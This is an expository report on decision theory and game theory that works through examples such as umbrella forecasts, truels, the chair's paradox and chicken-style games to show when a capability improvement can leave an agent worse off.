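# Does a more capable agent always do at least as well?

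## The argument that a new ability cannot hurt, and why it holds for an agent acting alone

Decision theory studies how one agent should choose when it is unsure what the world is like. Game theory studies what happens when several agents choose and each one's result depends on what the others do. Both fields share a standard argument about an agent that gains an ability, which may be an extra option, a way to use fewer resources on something it could already do, a better forecast or a longer memory. In this report, a *capability improvement* is any such change that takes nothing away. The agent can ignore the new ability and act exactly as before, so a sensible agent should end up at least as well off. Game Theory 101, a teaching site, gives an everyday version of the argument, which is that a person can always ignore information that does not help.

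The argument is sound for an agent acting alone, given some assumptions that are easy to overlook. It can fail when other agents are present, and economists have published cases of harmful information since at least the 1970s. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) study the same question for memory, partly because designers can deliberately build AI agents that forget.

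### The terms, by way of a dropped phone call

Ana in Lisbon and Ben in Toronto are on the phone when the line drops. Each can ring back or wait. If exactly one of them rings, the conversation resumes, which is worth 10 to each, and the one who rang pays 4 for the call. If both ring, both hear an engaged tone, and if both wait, nothing happens. Either way, each gets 0.

These numbers are *payoffs*, which measure how good an outcome is for a player. A *policy*, or strategy, is a full plan for what an agent does in every situation it can tell apart. Ana faces only one situation, so her policies are to ring, to wait, or to randomise between them with any probabilities. If she could see whether Ben's line was engaged, a policy would have to cover both cases. A *best response* is a policy that does at least as well as any other, given what the other players are doing. If Ben rings, Ana's best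 response is to wait, which gives her 10 rather than 0. If Ben waits, her best response is to ring, which gives her 6 rather than 0.

An *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the others. This game has three. In the first, Ben rings and Ana waits, so she gets 10 and he gets 6. In the second, they swap roles. In the third, each rings with probability 3/8 and expects a payoff of only 3.75, because they often both ring or both wait.

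Ana and Ben both want to talk, but each would rather the other paid. Their interests are partly shared and partly opposed, so they are playing a *general-sum game*. In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain is always the other side's loss. A *constant-sum game* is the same except that the payoffs add up to a fixed total that need not be zero. A player's *security level* is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Ana's is 3.75, which she guarantees by ringing with probability 5/8.

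Now suppose Ana's phone can only take incoming calls, and Ben knows it. She has in effect made a *commitment*, because Ben can see that she is bound to a policy before he chooses. She is the *leader*, Ben is the *follower*, and his best response is to call her.

### The argument stated and worked

Write *S* for the set of policies an agent has, and *u*(*s*) for the payoff it expects from policy *s* with everything else held fixed. After a capability improvement the agent has a set *S′* that contains every member of *S* and perhaps more. Then

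max of *u*(*s*) over *S* ≤ max of *u*(*s*) over *S′*.

The proof takes one step. Let *s*\* be the best policy in *S*. It also belongs to *S′*, so the best policy in *S′* does at least as well as *s*\*. Ahmed and Salow (2017) call this the Principle of Maximization in *Don't look now*, a paper on when it is rational to gather information before acting. The principle is hard to dispute, so a new ability can hurt the agent only if *S* does not lie inside *S′* or *u* has changed.

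Take a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it pays 6 in any weather. Leaving it at home pays 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, and the probability of rain is 0.5. With no forecast there are two policies. Leaving the umbrella is worth 5 on average, so the best available is 6. A perfect forecast turns the two policies into four:

| Forecast of rain | Forecast of dry weather | Expected payoff |
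|---|---|---|
| carry | carry | 6 |
| leave | leave | 5 |
| carry | leave | 8 |
| leave | carry | 3 |

The first two rows are the old policies, which the agent can still follow by doing the same thing whatever the forecast. Ahmed and Salow describe such plans as cases of vacuous dependence on the forecast. The last two rows are new. The third raises the best available payoff from 6 to 8, and the fourth is terrible, but the agent doesn't have to choose it.

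The statistician I. J. Good published a general proof for the case of information in 1967. Without the forecast, the person picks one act and gets its average over wet and dry days. With it, the person picks the best act for each forecast and gets the average of those best results. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, reduces the proof to one fact: the maximum of the averages is never greater than the average of the maxima. In the umbrella case, the maximum of the averages is 6, the larger of 6 and 5, and the average of the maxima is 8, which is half of 6 plus half of 10.

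The guarantee applies to the expected outcome, judged before the forecast arrives. A person who follows an imperfect forecast will sometimes get soaked on a day when their usual habit would have kept them dry.

### Noisier signals

Most forecasts are imperfect, and the umbrella example shows how errors reduce a forecast's value. Suppose the forecast is right with probability *q*, on wet and dry days alike. Someone who follows it carries the umbrella half the time, for a payoff of 6, and leaves it at home half the time, for an average payoff of 10*q*. The overall average is 3 + 5*q*, which is 8 for a perfect forecast and 7 for one that is right four times in five. At *q* = 0.6 the average is 6, the same as always carrying the umbrella. When *q* is between 0.5 and 0.6, the person does better to ignore the forecast, so its value is zero rather than negative.

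*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) addresses the general question of when one source of information is better than another for a single decision-maker. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gives a new proof of the central result and removes the restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. The result relies on the idea of *garbling*, which means adding noise to a source of information without adding any knowledge of the thing it describes. For example, suppose a messenger receives a perfect weather forecast and, one time in five, reverses it before passing it on. The listener then has a forecast that is right four times in five.

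Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, state the definition exactly. Let π(*s*|*k*) be the probability that a source gives signal *s* when the true state of the world is *k*. The source is more informative than another, with probabilities π′(*s′*|*k*), if there is a rule *Q* for replacing each signal *s* at random by some *s′* such that

π′(*s′*|*k*) = sum over *s* of π(*s*|*k*) · *Q*(*s′*|*s*)

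for every *s′* and *k*. The rule may look at the signal but not at the state. Blackwell's theorem is that one source does at least as well as another in every one-player decision problem, whatever the payoffs, if and only if it is more informative in this sense.

One half of the theorem repeats the argument about *S* and *S′*. A person with the clean signal can garble it privately and then do whatever a person with the noisy signal would have done, so they can achieve every result that the person with the noisy signal can. The *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* make the connection explicit by comparing experiments by the set of results that a decision-maker can achieve with each.

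The other, more consequential half is that when neither source is a garbling of the other, their ranking depends on the payoffs. Suppose a gloomy forecaster predicts rain on every wet day and on half the dry ones, while a cheerful one predicts dry weather on every dry day and on half the wet ones. With the payoffs above, the gloomy forecaster is worth 7 and the cheerful one 6.5. If the payoff for carrying the umbrella is 4 instead of 6, the gloomy forecaster is worth 5.5 and the cheerful one 6. So "better informed" is often not a well-defined comparison, even for one person. *Blackwell without Priors* (2025) proposes a related order that ranks every pair Blackwell's order ranks, and some that it leaves unranked. Hearing both forecasters is a capability improvement, but swapping one for the other is not, because it takes away the first one's forecasts.

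### Memory and skill as extra policies

The same is true of memory. A forgetful agent cannot distinguish some situations that an agent with a good memory can, so it has to act the same way in all of them. Berker and colleagues give an example in which a player must choose left several times in a row and then right the same number of times. Success scores 1, and any mistake ends the game with a score of 0. The player's memory resets after every round, so each round looks the same and the player can only go left with the same probability every time. The best probability is one half, which succeeds one time in sixteen when there are four rounds. A player who remembers can succeed every time, and could still toss a coin each round.

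The same paper measures the gain as the ratio of the payoff with perfect memory to the payoff without it, and proves that the ratio is never below 1 for a single player who chooses optimally. The ratio is exactly 1, meaning no gain, if the game has no chance events and the player never passes through the same situation twice without knowing it.

Information and memory, then, give an agent more policies. The *normal form* of a game lists every full policy of every player and the payoffs that each combination produces, so a player with more information has a broader set of policies in that list. Gossner (2010), in *Ability and knowledge*, proves the converse. If some players have more policies in the second of two normal forms than in the first, then there are two games of incomplete information, with exactly those normal forms, in which the same players know more in the second game.

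Someone who cannot open a locked safe can press the same buttons as someone who can, and lacks only the combination. The ability to open the safe can therefore be described as knowledge. For the same reason, a result about extra options and a result about extra information are often the same result described in two ways. This equivalence does not show whether extra options or extra information benefit the agent who has them.

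### What has to be true of the agent and the world

The argument requires that the agent can still follow its old policy after gaining the new ability. Schwarz describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and prefers the novel for its suspense. A free plot summary would name the villain. After reading it, the reader would choose the biography and be less happy than if they had never seen the summary. The natural explanation is that the summary removes the option of reading the novel without knowing the villain, and so was never a capability improvement. That is reasonable, but it means that one cannot always tell from the outside whether a piece of information counts as an improvement.

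The argument also assumes that thinking does not lower the person's payoff. A forecast that costs money to consult does no harm if the person can decline to consult it. But a larger menu can hurt even someone who ends up with the old choice, because they still have to consider the new options. The forecast raises the best umbrella payoff by 2, so the person is worse off if the added time and worry of sorting through four plans instead of two outweigh that gain. Berker and colleagues point to work on games in which computation lowers a player's payoff, where deliberately forgetting something can be rational.

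The argument requires that nothing in the world react to the ability itself. Schwarz illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to also take a second box holding $1,000. The agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. An agent who looks will take both boxes, since the extra $1,000 is there whatever it sees, and the predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. Evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the news of it would be, therefore recommends refusing the free look. Causal decision theory, which counts only an act's effects, does not recommend refusing here, but Schwarz constructs another case with a predictor who anticipates the looking, and there it does.

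Last, the agent must choose well both before and after it gains the ability. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in 60 directions. A glance narrows the position down to the true one and its two neighbours. The agent can buy a bet on "odd" or a bet on "even", each costing 60 cents and paying $1 if it wins. Before looking, each bet is worth 50 cents, so the agent buys neither. Suppose the hand is at 53. A glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so "even" now seems worth about 67 cents. The agent buys it and loses. The same happens at every position, and the agent can work this out before looking.

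The larger set of options included "look, then buy nothing", but the agent's beliefs after looking lead it to choose something else. One can object that perception does not work like this, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that this objection is not obviously correct. They replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make one's act depend on the true answer to a question whenever one can do so freely. That advice is safe because it lets the agent choose among whole plans, including the old policies.

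### A self-consistent plan worth almost nothing

The requirement to choose well is stronger than it sounds. Berker and colleagues show this with a single-player game in which a player who gains perfect memory, and chooses well by one reasonable standard, may end up with almost nothing.

The player turns left or right, and then left or right again. Left twice is worth 1, right and then left is worth some tiny amount ε, and in a minimal version of the example everything else is worth 0. At the second turn, the forgetful player does not remember the first. Left is the better second turn whichever way it turned first, and given that, left is the better first turn, so its only stable plan is the optimal one of turning left twice.

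With memory, the player can plan separately for a second turn that follows a right and one that follows a left. Suppose the plan is to go right first, then left after a right, or right after a left. This plan yields ε, which is close to worthless. Changing the first turn to left would lead to a right on the second turn and a payoff of 0. Changing the second turn after a right would lose ε. Changing the second turn after a left would make no difference, because the player never gets there. Each decision is therefore the best one given the others, and the player can do better only by changing two decisions at once.

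A plan that passes this check is called an EDT equilibrium, after evidential decision theory. Its counterpart in causal decision theory, the CDT equilibrium, allows the same bad plan. Both treat the player as a team of separate decision-makers, one for each situation the player can tell apart.

The formal argument still holds, and the best plan is worth 1, as before. But an agent that improves its plan one decision at a time can get stuck where a more forgetful agent could not.

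The problem can be fixed by also testing the player's choices in situations that its plan avoids. An acceptable plan must be the limit of a sequence of plans that give every action some small probability. Along that sequence, the gain from changing any one decision, measured as if the player had reached it, must shrink to zero. If the player occasionally turns left by accident, the bad second turn lowers its payoff by nearly 1 each time, so the plan fails the test. Berker and colleagues define this stricter standard for the evidential version and take the causal version from earlier work by Nicolas Lambert, Adrian Marple and Yoav Shoham. Under either version, a lone player with perfect memory can only settle on an optimal plan, so even the worst acceptable plan is no worse than before. This guarantee does not extend to partial improvements in memory. Berker and colleagues also give a one-player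 game in which remembering somewhat more, but not everything, allows a bad plan to pass the stricter test.

### Where the argument stops

With a second player, Ana's payoff depends on her policy *s* and on Ben's policy *t*. The argument still holds for each fixed *t*, because the best she can do against it from *S′* is at least as good as the best she could do from *S*. But Ben chose *t* with her old abilities in mind. If he learns of her new ability, he may switch to another policy *t′*, and the best she can do against *t′* may be worse than what she got against *t*. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot whose customer walks away once it has perfect memory.

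The argument therefore applies to a *secret improvement*, one the other players don't know about, because *t* does not change, but it may not apply to a *known improvement*.

Saying that a player "does worse" after a known improvement means comparing an equilibrium before the improvement with one after it. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015) point out in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that a game may have several equilibria, and nothing determines which two to compare. For example, if Ana learns to juggle, the phone game keeps the same three equilibria. But someone who compares the equilibrium where Ben rings, before the lessons, with the one where Ana rings, after them, will conclude that juggling lowered her payoff by 4.

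Berker and colleagues avoid that nonsense by using a consistent rule, comparing either the best equilibrium before with the best after, or the worst with the worst. The two rules can disagree. When Ana's phone only takes incoming calls, the game has one equilibrium, in which Ben rings and Ana gets 10. If she gets a phone that can dial, and Ben knows it, that equilibrium survives, but the equilibria worth 6 and 3.75 are added. She therefore loses nothing by the best-case rule and 6.25 by the worst-case rule. The best-case rule is the one to use for finding out what the ability makes impossible, and the worst-case rule for finding out what it newly allows.

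The problem of multiple equilibria tends to grow with ability. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2007), in *More strategies, more Nash equilibria*, identify a class of two-player games, common in economic models, in which larger sets of policies go with more equilibria. The clearest demonstrations of harm avoid this problem by using games with only one equilibrium both before and after the change. Two-player zero-sum games also avoid it because, as Lehrer and Rosenberg note, they have a unique equilibrium payoff, and more information never lowers that payoff for the player who receives it.

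## Contests of pure opposition: two players, then three

When two players' interests are completely opposed, making one player more capable cannot lower that player's equilibrium payoff, even if the opponent knows all about the improvement. The opponent will usually respond, which may reduce the gain but cannot turn it into a loss.

### Why the opponent's response does no harm

Let *u*(*s*, *t*) be the first player's payoff when it uses policy *s* and its opponent uses *t*. In a zero-sum game the opponent gets −*u*(*s*, *t*). Each policy *s* comes with a guarantee, which is the lowest payoff it can produce against any *t*. The first player's security level *v* is the largest of these guarantees:

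*v* = max over *s* of (min over *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*)).

In any equilibrium, with policies *s*\* and *t*\*, the first player's payoff is exactly *v*. It is at least *v* because *s*\* is a best response to *t*\*, and the first player could have used the policy that guarantees *v*. It is at most *v* because the opponent wants *u* to be as low as possible and *t*\* is a best response to *s*\*, so no other *t* would give the first player less. The equilibrium payoff is therefore the payoff that *s*\* guarantees, and no policy guarantees more than *v*.

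The rest repeats the argument about *S* and *S′*. If the first player's set of policies grows, it still contains the policy that guaranteed *v*. The opponent's policies haven't changed, so that policy still guarantees *v*. The new security level is therefore at least *v*, and so is the new equilibrium payoff.

(The proof assumes that an equilibrium exists. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 ensures this when each player has finitely many options and may randomise. Some games with infinitely many options have no equilibrium at all.)

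The opponent's response to the improvement is harmless because the guarantee already allowed for it. Any policy the opponent switches to was already available to it, and the agent's old policy guaranteed *v* against that too. The same is true of repeated zero-sum games between simple machines, where a larger machine can carry out more policies.

### Matching pennies with a third row

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Each player's best plan is to show heads half the time, and the value of the game to the row player is 0. Suppose the row player gains a third option, which is to keep the coin in a pocket and collect 0.5 if the column player shows heads. The row player's payoffs are now:

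| Row player | Column player shows heads | Column player shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | −1 |
| Tails | −1 | 1 |
| Pocket | 0.5 | 0 |

The pocket alone guarantees only 0, which is no better than before. But suppose the row player shows tails with probability *y* and otherwise uses the pocket. Against heads this earns −*y* + 0.5(1 − *y*), or 0.5 − 1.5*y*. Against tails it earns *y*. The two are equal when *y* = 0.2, so the row player can guarantee 0.2 by showing tails a fifth of the time.

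The column player can hold the row player to that figure by showing heads with probability 0.4. Heads then earns the row player 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, tails earns 0.2, and the pocket earns 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. No row earns more than 0.2, so the value of the game has risen from 0 to 0.2.

If the row player had kept the pocket secret, the column player would have continued to show heads half the time, and the row player would have earned 0.25 by using the pocket. The column player's response lowers the row player's payoff by 0.05. After that response, the row player would still earn 0 by returning to the old policy of tossing a fair coin.

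### An improvement that both players get

The proof requires the opponent's policies to stay the same, which is easy to forget when the improvement is new information. *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) gives a zero-sum example. The row player picks top or bottom, the column player picks left or right, and the world is in one of two equally likely states. The row player gets 1 for top and left in either state, 1 for bottom and right in only one of the states, and 0 otherwise.

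If neither player knows the state, the row player's equilibrium payoff is 1/3. If only the row player learns it, the payoff rises to 1/2, consistent with the proof. If the state is announced to both players, the payoff falls to 1/4, because the column player can now safely pick right every time in the state where bottom and right pay nothing. The announcement makes both players more capable, but here the column player benefits more.

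### Lower costs, and what the proof really needs

A player's existing options can also improve. Seeman (2013), in *I'd Rather Stay Stupid*, asks whether a player can end up worse off when its payoff rises, or at least does not fall, for every combination of actions. A faster computer can raise payoffs in this way by reducing the time it takes to work out what to do. An option that a player doesn't have can be treated as one with an infinitely negative payoff, so this question is close to the one about extra policies.

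Seeman's Theorem 3.1 starts from a two-player constant-sum game and raises one player's payoffs in this way. The other player's payoffs may change in any way, so the new game need not be constant-sum. In any equilibrium of the new game, the improved player gets at least as much as it got in the old one. Its old policy guaranteed it *v*, and still does, because none of its payoffs has fallen. This guarantee holds whatever the opponent does, so it holds even if the opponent's aims have changed.

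In every game, with any number of players, a best response earns at least the security level, and a capability improvement never lowers the security level. So a known improvement can hurt only a player who was previously getting more than its security level. When both players best-respond in a two-player constant-sum game, neither gets more than its security level. Ana, whose phone could only take incoming calls, got 10, although she could guarantee herself only 0 because Ben might not call.

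Seeman then looks at nearly constant-sum games, where the payoffs add up to a fixed total before each player pays a cost that depends on its own action. If only one player's costs vary, that player still cannot end up worse off if they are lowered (Theorem 3.2). The proof gives the opponent a bonus equal to whatever the first player spends. The opponent can't influence the bonus, so it behaves as before, and the first player's payoff doesn't change. The payoffs now add up to a fixed total, so Theorem 3.1 applies.

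If both players' costs vary, the result fails. In Seeman's counterexample, the first player chooses up or down and the second chooses left or right. Up costs the first player 1.5, and right costs the second player 3.5. The table lists the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| Actions | No costs | Both pay their costs | Only the second player pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, left | 6, 0 | 4.5, 0 | 6, 0 |
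| Up, right | 2, 4 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 0.5 |
| Down, left | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Down, right | 1, 5 | 1, 1.5 | 1, 1.5 |

When both players face a penalty, the first wants to go up against left and down against right, while the second wants to go right against up and left against down. In the only equilibrium, each tosses a fair coin, and the first player averages 2.5. If the first player's penalty is removed, up becomes its better move whatever the second player does, so the second player always goes right and the first player gets 2.

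The first player's security level has risen from 1 to 2. But it was getting 2.5 before the change, and the 1.5 above its old security level depended on the second player going left half the time. If the second player hadn't known about the change, it would still have gone left half the time, and the first player would have averaged 4.

The two players compete for a fixed total, but they share an interest in not wasting money on costs. After the change, the second player spends 3.5 every time instead of half the time, and both players end up poorer. Seeman also gives games further from pure opposition in which a cheaper option harms the player who has it.

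### Three players with one prize

With three players, the result can fail even without costs or waste. A *truel* is a duel with three contestants. Ferguson explains in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* that, since Clark Kinnaird's 1946 puzzle book, the contestants have customarily fired at each other's balloons rather than at each other. A player whose balloon bursts is out, and the owner of the last balloon wins. The players' chances of winning add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum.

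Suppose that A, B and C fire in that order, again and again, and that each must aim at one of the others. A never misses, B hits 80% of the time and C hits 50% of the time. Everyone knows these figures. A fires first and has two choices:

- If A bursts B's balloon, C fires next. C hits with probability 0.5, and if C misses, A wins on the next shot. A's chance is 0.5.
- If A bursts C's balloon, B fires next and hits with probability 0.8. A's chance is 0.2.

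A aims at B, and C wins half the time. If C's accuracy rises to 90%, A has a 10% chance of winning by aiming at B and a 20% chance by aiming at C. A therefore aims at C, who is eliminated before firing a shot. C's improved accuracy has reduced C's chance of winning from 50% to zero.

C benefits from improving its accuracy up to 80%, because A still aims at B and C's chance of winning equals its accuracy. Once C overtakes B, A aims at C instead, which hurts C's chances. If C had reached 90% in secret, A would still have aimed at B, and C would have won 90% of the time.

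Ignoring the new skill would help C only if A could see that C was committed to doing so, for example because C's gun had a bent barrel. C can still shoot like a 50% marksman by deliberately missing four times in nine, but A has no reason to expect that. If A spares C and bursts B's balloon, C's next shot decides the contest, and C will want to take it with full accuracy.

In a two-player contest, A's best move is always the worst one for C. With three players, A wants to win, and whether this is good or bad for C depends on B. At 50% accuracy, C was getting far more than its security level, which is 0 because A can always aim at C. C's improvement also hurts A, whose chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Only B benefits, and its chance rises from 0 to 0.8.

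### How often better aim hurts

The most accurate player can be the least likely to win even without A's perfect aim or a fixed firing order. In 1954 the economist Martin Shubik proposed a version in which chance picks who fires next, with every remaining player equally likely. Ferguson reports Shubik's results for accuracies of 80%, 60% and 40%. The best shot wins with probability 0.296, the middle one with 0.333 and the worst with 0.370.

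The players' choice of target explains this. *Truel in the Sun* (2020) sets out the reasoning for truels in which players fire in turn and may not shoot into the air. The choice of target matters only if the shot hits, because the shooter is then left in a duel with the remaining player. Each player therefore aims at the stronger of their two opponents, so that a hit leaves them facing the weaker one.

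Shubik's figures then follow from simple arithmetic. In a duel with a random order of fire, each player's chance of winning is their accuracy divided by the sum of both accuracies. The 80% player scores the first hit with probability 0.8/1.8. This eliminates the 60% player, and the 40% player then has a 0.4/1.2 chance of winning the duel against the 80% player. Otherwise, the first hit eliminates the 80% player, and the 40% player has a 0.4/1.0 chance against the 60% player. The 40% player's total chance of winning is therefore 0.148 + 0.222 = 0.370.

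The same steps show what happens to that player, again called C, as its aim gets better while the other two stay at 80% and 60%:

| C's accuracy | Who aims at C at the start | C's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | nobody | 0.370 |
| 59% | nobody | 0.467 |
| 61% | the 80% shot | 0.303 |
| 79% | the 80% shot | 0.361 |
| 81% | both | 0.211 |
| 100% | both | 0.260 |

Better aim helps C as long as it doesn't change anyone's target. Each time C becomes more accurate than an opponent, someone starts aiming at C, and C's chance of winning drops sharply. C does worse with perfect accuracy than with 40% accuracy.

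Ferguson also lets the players choose their accuracies before they play Shubik's version. They choose in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, and the rules don't penalize higher accuracy. The first player chooses 50%, the second 100%, and the third just below 50%. Their chances of winning are then about 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12, respectively. If the first player chose 100% instead, the second would choose just below that and the third just below the second, and the first player's chance of winning would be only about 1/6.

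D. Marc Kilgour began the systematic analysis of truels in the 1970s. When players fire simultaneously, he found many cases with a single equilibrium in which the worst shot is the most likely to survive. *Truel in the Sun* describes a 1997 article in which Kilgour and Steven Brams compared a wide range of rules. The players' chances of survival can fall in any order, including the reverse of their skill. Small changes to the rules, such as the number of rounds, can greatly change optimal play, but Kilgour and Brams consider "the weakness of being the best marksman" quite robust.

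A player can also save itself by giving up its only weapon, provided the others see it do so. Suppose that all three players are perfect shots with one bullet each, that they fire in a fixed order, and that they may fire into the air. If the first player hits someone, the remaining opponent will use its bullet on the first player. So the first player fires into the air. The second player then has no reason to shoot the first, who is now harmless, and shoots the third, who still has a bullet.

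The best marksman is not always at a disadvantage, however. Suppose players may pass, and three passes in a row end the game with nobody winning. The two better shots can then sometimes pass until the weakest player has to shoot at someone, and some such equilibria give the best marksman the best chance of winning. The same game also has the more familiar equilibria in which the two better shots fire at each other.

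### The chair's paradox

Voting provides an example with no shooting and no chance of missing. A housing cooperative has money for one project. The committee consists of a chair, Dina and Emil, and each has one vote. The project with the most votes wins. They value the projects as follows, and all three know it:

| | Roof | Garden | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Dina | 1 | 0 | 3 |
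| Emil | 0 | 3 | 1 |

These preferences are *cyclic*. Different majorities prefer the roof to the garden, the garden to the lift, and the lift to the roof. The values in each column add up to 4, so this is again a constant-sum game.

Suppose first that the committee settles ties by drawing lots. If each member votes for their favourite, each project gets one vote and each member's expected payoff is 4/3. No member can do better by voting differently while the other two vote for their favourites. If Dina voted for the roof instead of the lift, for example, the roof would win for certain and she would get 1. Voting for one's favourite is never worse here than any other vote, whatever the other two do, and is sometimes better.

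Now give the chair a casting vote, meaning the power to settle ties as she likes. She could still draw lots, so this takes nothing away from her. But when a tie comes she will choose the roof, and the others know that. Granic and Wagner (2018), in *Where Power Resides in Committees*, go through the reasoning, which Robin Farquharson published in 1969:

1. If Dina and Emil vote for the same project, the chair's vote makes no difference. If they split, the chair gets whatever she votes for. So she votes for the roof.
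2. Dina expects this. The roof will now win unless she and Emil agree on something else, and the only thing she prefers to the roof is the lift. So she votes for the lift.
3. Emil expects both votes. If he votes for the garden, there is a tie and the chair picks the roof, which he likes least. If he votes for the lift, it wins. So he votes for the lift.

The casting vote takes the chair from 4/3 to 0, her worst outcome. Emil also loses a little, going from 4/3 to 1, while Dina, who gained no power, gets 3. Without the casting vote, Emil could vote for the garden and have a one-in-three chance of getting it, but now voting for the garden would result in the roof.

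*PDL as a Multi-Agent Strategy Logic* (2013) makes a similar comparison. If a tie stands, it is worth 1 to each of three voters. A rule that breaks the tie in one voter's favour would give that voter 2 if everybody voted sincerely, but it also gives the other two a reason to combine against that voter.

The comparison with drawing lots depends on how much the members like their second choice. If they valued it at 2 instead of 1, each would rather have it for certain than take a one-in-three chance on every project. Every pair would then have a reason to combine even without a casting vote, and it is hard to say which pair would succeed.

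The paradox also depends on ruling out some equilibria. Granic and Wagner list five in which nobody randomises. In three, the whole committee votes for the same project, so no single member can change the result. In another, Dina supports the roof and the chair wins. The unanimous equilibria also exist when the committee draws lots, so the casting vote changes neither the chair's best equilibrium outcome nor her worst. It harms her only if one assumes that members avoid any vote that is never better and sometimes worse than another, and expect each other to do the same.

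Granic and Wagner tested the theory by having 96 people in Konstanz play the game for money, four times each and never twice with the same partners. The chair's favourite should never have won, but it won 56% of the time, and only 37% of the votes followed the predicted pattern. This was mainly because the member in Dina's position often sided with the chair. This happened more often when the chair had earned the position by doing well at an earlier task, but even chairs picked at random got their favourite in 52% of votes. Four rounds don't give people much time to learn, but the experiment is still good evidence that a casting vote can help its holder when the other members don't think strategically.

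Even with perfectly strategic voters, the paradox does not always hold. *The Chairman's Paradox Revisited* (Braham and Steffen, 2007) considers every possible combination of preferences for three voters and three alternatives. The chair is less likely than the others to get what she wants if nobody is indifferent between two alternatives, but more likely if voters can be indifferent.

The chair is also better off if the others don't know what she wants. Dina and Emil combine against the roof because they are sure the chair will choose it. In *The Bayesian chair voting game*, Granic finds that when the other members are unsure of the chair's preferences, there are also equilibria in which her favourite wins. Participants' votes in a laboratory test of that version closely matched the theory.

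## A better option that leaves a player worse off

The chair's paradox requires three voters and an assumption about how they vote. When interests partly overlap, a better option can leave a player worse off even in a two-player game, and the smallest example requires very little strategic thinking from either player.

Rosa and Carl share a flat, and Rosa can't cook. If Carl makes dinner, Rosa gets 3 and Carl gets 1. If he doesn't, they go hungry and get −1 each. So Carl cooks.

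Then Rosa learns a recipe, and Carl knows she has. Each must now decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to cook. If both cook, Rosa enjoys the extra dish and gets 4, while Carl, who has a small appetite, still gets 1. If only Rosa cooks, she gets 0 for feeding them both, and Carl gets 2 for a dinner he didn't have to cook. The table lists Rosa's payoff, then Carl's.

| | Carl cooks | Carl doesn't cook |
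|---|---|---|
| Rosa doesn't cook | 3, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Rosa cooks | 4, 1 | 0, 2 |

Rosa is better off by 1 if she cooks, whatever Carl does. Carl can work this out, so he expects her to cook, and his best response is not to cook. Rosa ends up with 0 instead of 3. Her security level has risen from −1 to 0, but she used to get much more than her security level and now she gets exactly that.

The game has only one equilibrium before Rosa learns the recipe and only one after, so the loss doesn't depend on which equilibria one compares. It also requires little reasoning from Carl, who only has to expect Rosa to take the better of her two options.

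The numbers come from Seeman, who gives them without a story and presents the change as a subsidy. In Seeman's version, the row player has both options from the start, but the one that corresponds to cooking has payoffs 2 lower than in the cooking example, so it is always worse by 1 than not cooking. A subsidy of 2 makes it always better by 1. The player ends up 3 worse off than without the subsidy, even counting the 2 received.

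A subsidy below 1 changes nothing, because Rosa still doesn't cook. Just above 1, she starts cooking, Carl stops, and her payoff drops from 3 to just above −1. Each further unit of subsidy raises her payoff by one unit, so the subsidy has to reach 5 before she is back to 3. The marksman in the truel faced the same kind of drop when an opponent changed targets.

### Why Rosa can't simply ignore the recipe

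Rosa can still choose not to cook. The argument for a lone agent relies on an old policy bringing the old payoff, but Rosa's 3 depended on Carl cooking as well as on her not cooking. If she goes back to her old policy after Carl has stopped, she gets −1, which is even worse than 0.

Rosa could instead promise Carl that she will never use the recipe. If he believes her and cooks, she gets 4 by breaking the promise and 3 by keeping it. If he doesn't believe her and doesn't cook, she gets 0 by breaking it and −1 by keeping it. She does better by breaking it in both cases, and Carl knows this, so the promise gives him no reason to cook, even if she is sincere when she makes it. The promise would work if she disliked breaking her word enough to outweigh a gain of 1, but then the payoffs in the table would be wrong.

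Before she learned the recipe, Rosa didn't have to promise anything. Carl cooked because he knew that nobody else would.

If Rosa had kept the recipe secret, Carl would have gone on cooking and she would have got 4. The recipe therefore raises her payoff by 1 if it is secret and lowers it by 3 if Carl knows about it. Seeman describes students who keep an ability secret for a similar reason. A school gives a test of ten questions and puts everyone who answers at least seven into an honours class. The students get a small reward for each answer. Moderately able students could answer all ten and then pass the honours class, but only by working hard. They stop at six questions, for a total payoff of 106 instead of 101. The school never discovers its mistake, because nobody it places in the honours class fails. The students gain by ignoring their ability because the school sees only their answers.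 Rosa could not gain in the same way by ignoring the recipe, because Carl already knows about it.

### A faster computer, and a weaker kind of evidence

Seeman also gives an example closer to computing. Two players get the same large number. Each can either factor it, which means finding smaller numbers that multiply to give it, or leave the job to the other player. The table lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

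| | Player 2 factors | Player 2 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 factors | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Player 1 doesn't | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

This is a form of *chicken*, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

Suppose that in 2040 player 1 has an excellent conventional computer, which can't factor the number, and player 2 has a quantum computer, which can factor it without penalty. In the only equilibrium, player 2 factors and player 1 gets 3. If player 1 gets a quantum computer too, this is still an equilibrium, but there are two more. In one, player 1 factors and gets 1. In the other, each player factors with probability 11/13 and expects 1, because leaving the factoring to the other player yields 3 × 11/13 − 10 × 2/13 = 1, the same as factoring.

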